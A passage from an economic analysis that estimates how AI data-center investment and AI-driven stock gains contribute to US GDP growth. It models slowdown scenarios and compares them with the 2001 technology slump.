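| 2028 | $1,190 billion | +$110 billion | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| 2029 | $1,150 billion | -$40 billion | -0.13% | -0.03% |

The companies would spend 39 percent more in 2027 than in 2026 but add slightly less to growth. In 2029 they would spend almost 50 percent more than in 2026, but their spending would subtract from growth. To keep adding as much to growth each year as they did in 2026, they would need to spend about $1.86 trillion in 2029.

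Baynes instead concludes from the same forecasts that spending will remain extraordinarily high even if it grows more slowly. The level of spending is the right measure for bond investors to watch because companies have to finance the full amount each year.

The sums in the table are only a rough guide to US growth. They are worldwide totals in current dollars, so they include spending on data centers in Europe and Asia and rise when chip prices rise. They also include spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, which also includes its warehouses. But the totals leave out data centers that developers build and lease to the five companies.

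The forecasts for later years may be too low. Furman notes that analysts keep raising theirs, and Goldman's forecast of nearly $1.2 trillion for 2027 would make that year's increase larger than 2026's. A larger increase would delay the slowdown in growth but make the eventual drop bigger.

### What could soften a slowdown

Most of the direct loss would be in imports. If hyperscalers cut US spending by $100 billion, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would lose about $75 billion in sales.

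Other US investment has room to recover. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, inflation-adjusted construction spending fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. Regaining that 0.7 percent of GDP would add about $210 billion a year, more than the US-made part of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending increase.

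Besides AI, EPI blames that weakness on uncertainty about tariffs and other government policies, and Knightley points to the end of a federal subsidy program for chip factories. Lower interest rates would help home builders most, though usually only after months. The Fed might hesitate to cut rates while inflation is well above its target.

Productivity gains could also replace investment as a source of growth if companies learn to produce more with AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) expect large and lasting gains eventually, but find that the effect so far is small and that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before the current AI tools.

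If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession".

### If share prices fell at the same time

Knightley bases his figure of $144 billion a year in extra household spending on a rise in financial assets from $109 trillion to $142 trillion over three and a half years. Not all of that rise came from AI. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, because most of the gains went to wealthy people, who spend a smaller share of them. The extra spending equals 0.44 percent of GDP. As with data centers, the contribution to growth ends when share prices stop rising, even if they never fall.

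EPI considers a drop of about a quarter in share prices, which would bring them closer to their usual level relative to profits and reduce household wealth by about $10 trillion. If households cut annual spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less a year, or 0.65 percent of GDP. By the same method, a one-day fall like the 4.4 percent drop on November 5 would reduce spending by about $35 billion a year if prices did not recover.

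A fall in shares and a cut in investment would probably come together, since both would follow from doubts about AI profits. Suppose the hyperscalers cut capex by a fifth in the same year that households lose $10 trillion:

| Contribution to growth | 2026 | Year of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex, after imports | +0.3 points | -0.1 points |
| Spending from changes in share prices | +0.4 points | -0.7 points |
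| Total | +0.7 points | -0.8 points |

Growth would lose the 0.7 percentage points that AI had been adding and another 0.8 points. An economy growing at 2.3 percent would slow to about 0.8 percent, before any help from lower interest rates or other investment. This is worse than Furman's result because it assumes a larger fall in share prices and no such help. The economy would come close to a recession without necessarily entering one, and most of the slowdown would come from the fall in share prices.

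### The slump of 2001

US companies invested heavily in computers, software and telephone networks in the late 1990s, then cut back. Official data show that business investment grew by about 9 percent in 2000, then fell by about 2 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2002. GDP growth fell from about 4 percent in 2000 to 1 percent in 2001, when the economy was in recession from March to November. Business investment was a little over 14 percent of GDP, so its contribution to GDP growth went from about +1.3 points to -0.3. That 1.6-point drop accounts for roughly half of the fall in growth. Falling share prices and companies running down their inventories explain some of the rest.

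AI investment is now large enough for a similar swing, at least before subtracting imports. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, estimates that AI contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. CFO Dive reports that technology investment contributed 0.81 points in 2000. EPI found the AI boom much smaller than the 1990s boom, but its data stop in 2025 and it counts only the amount above technology's usual contribution. That amount was about 0.35 points in the first half of 2025. Furman now puts data centers and their equipment at 2.5 percent of GDP, more than the telecom boom reached.

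Because so much AI equipment comes from abroad, a slump as deep as 2001's would probably eliminate fewer American factory jobs than that one did. The financing may be a greater danger. EPI argues that the 2001 crash did not spread through the financial system because technology companies had raised money mostly by selling shares, so shareholders took the losses. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily, though, and WorldCom's 2002 bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time. EPI was also reassured in early 2026 that companies were paying for the AI buildout mainly from their own cash, but the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow later turned negative.
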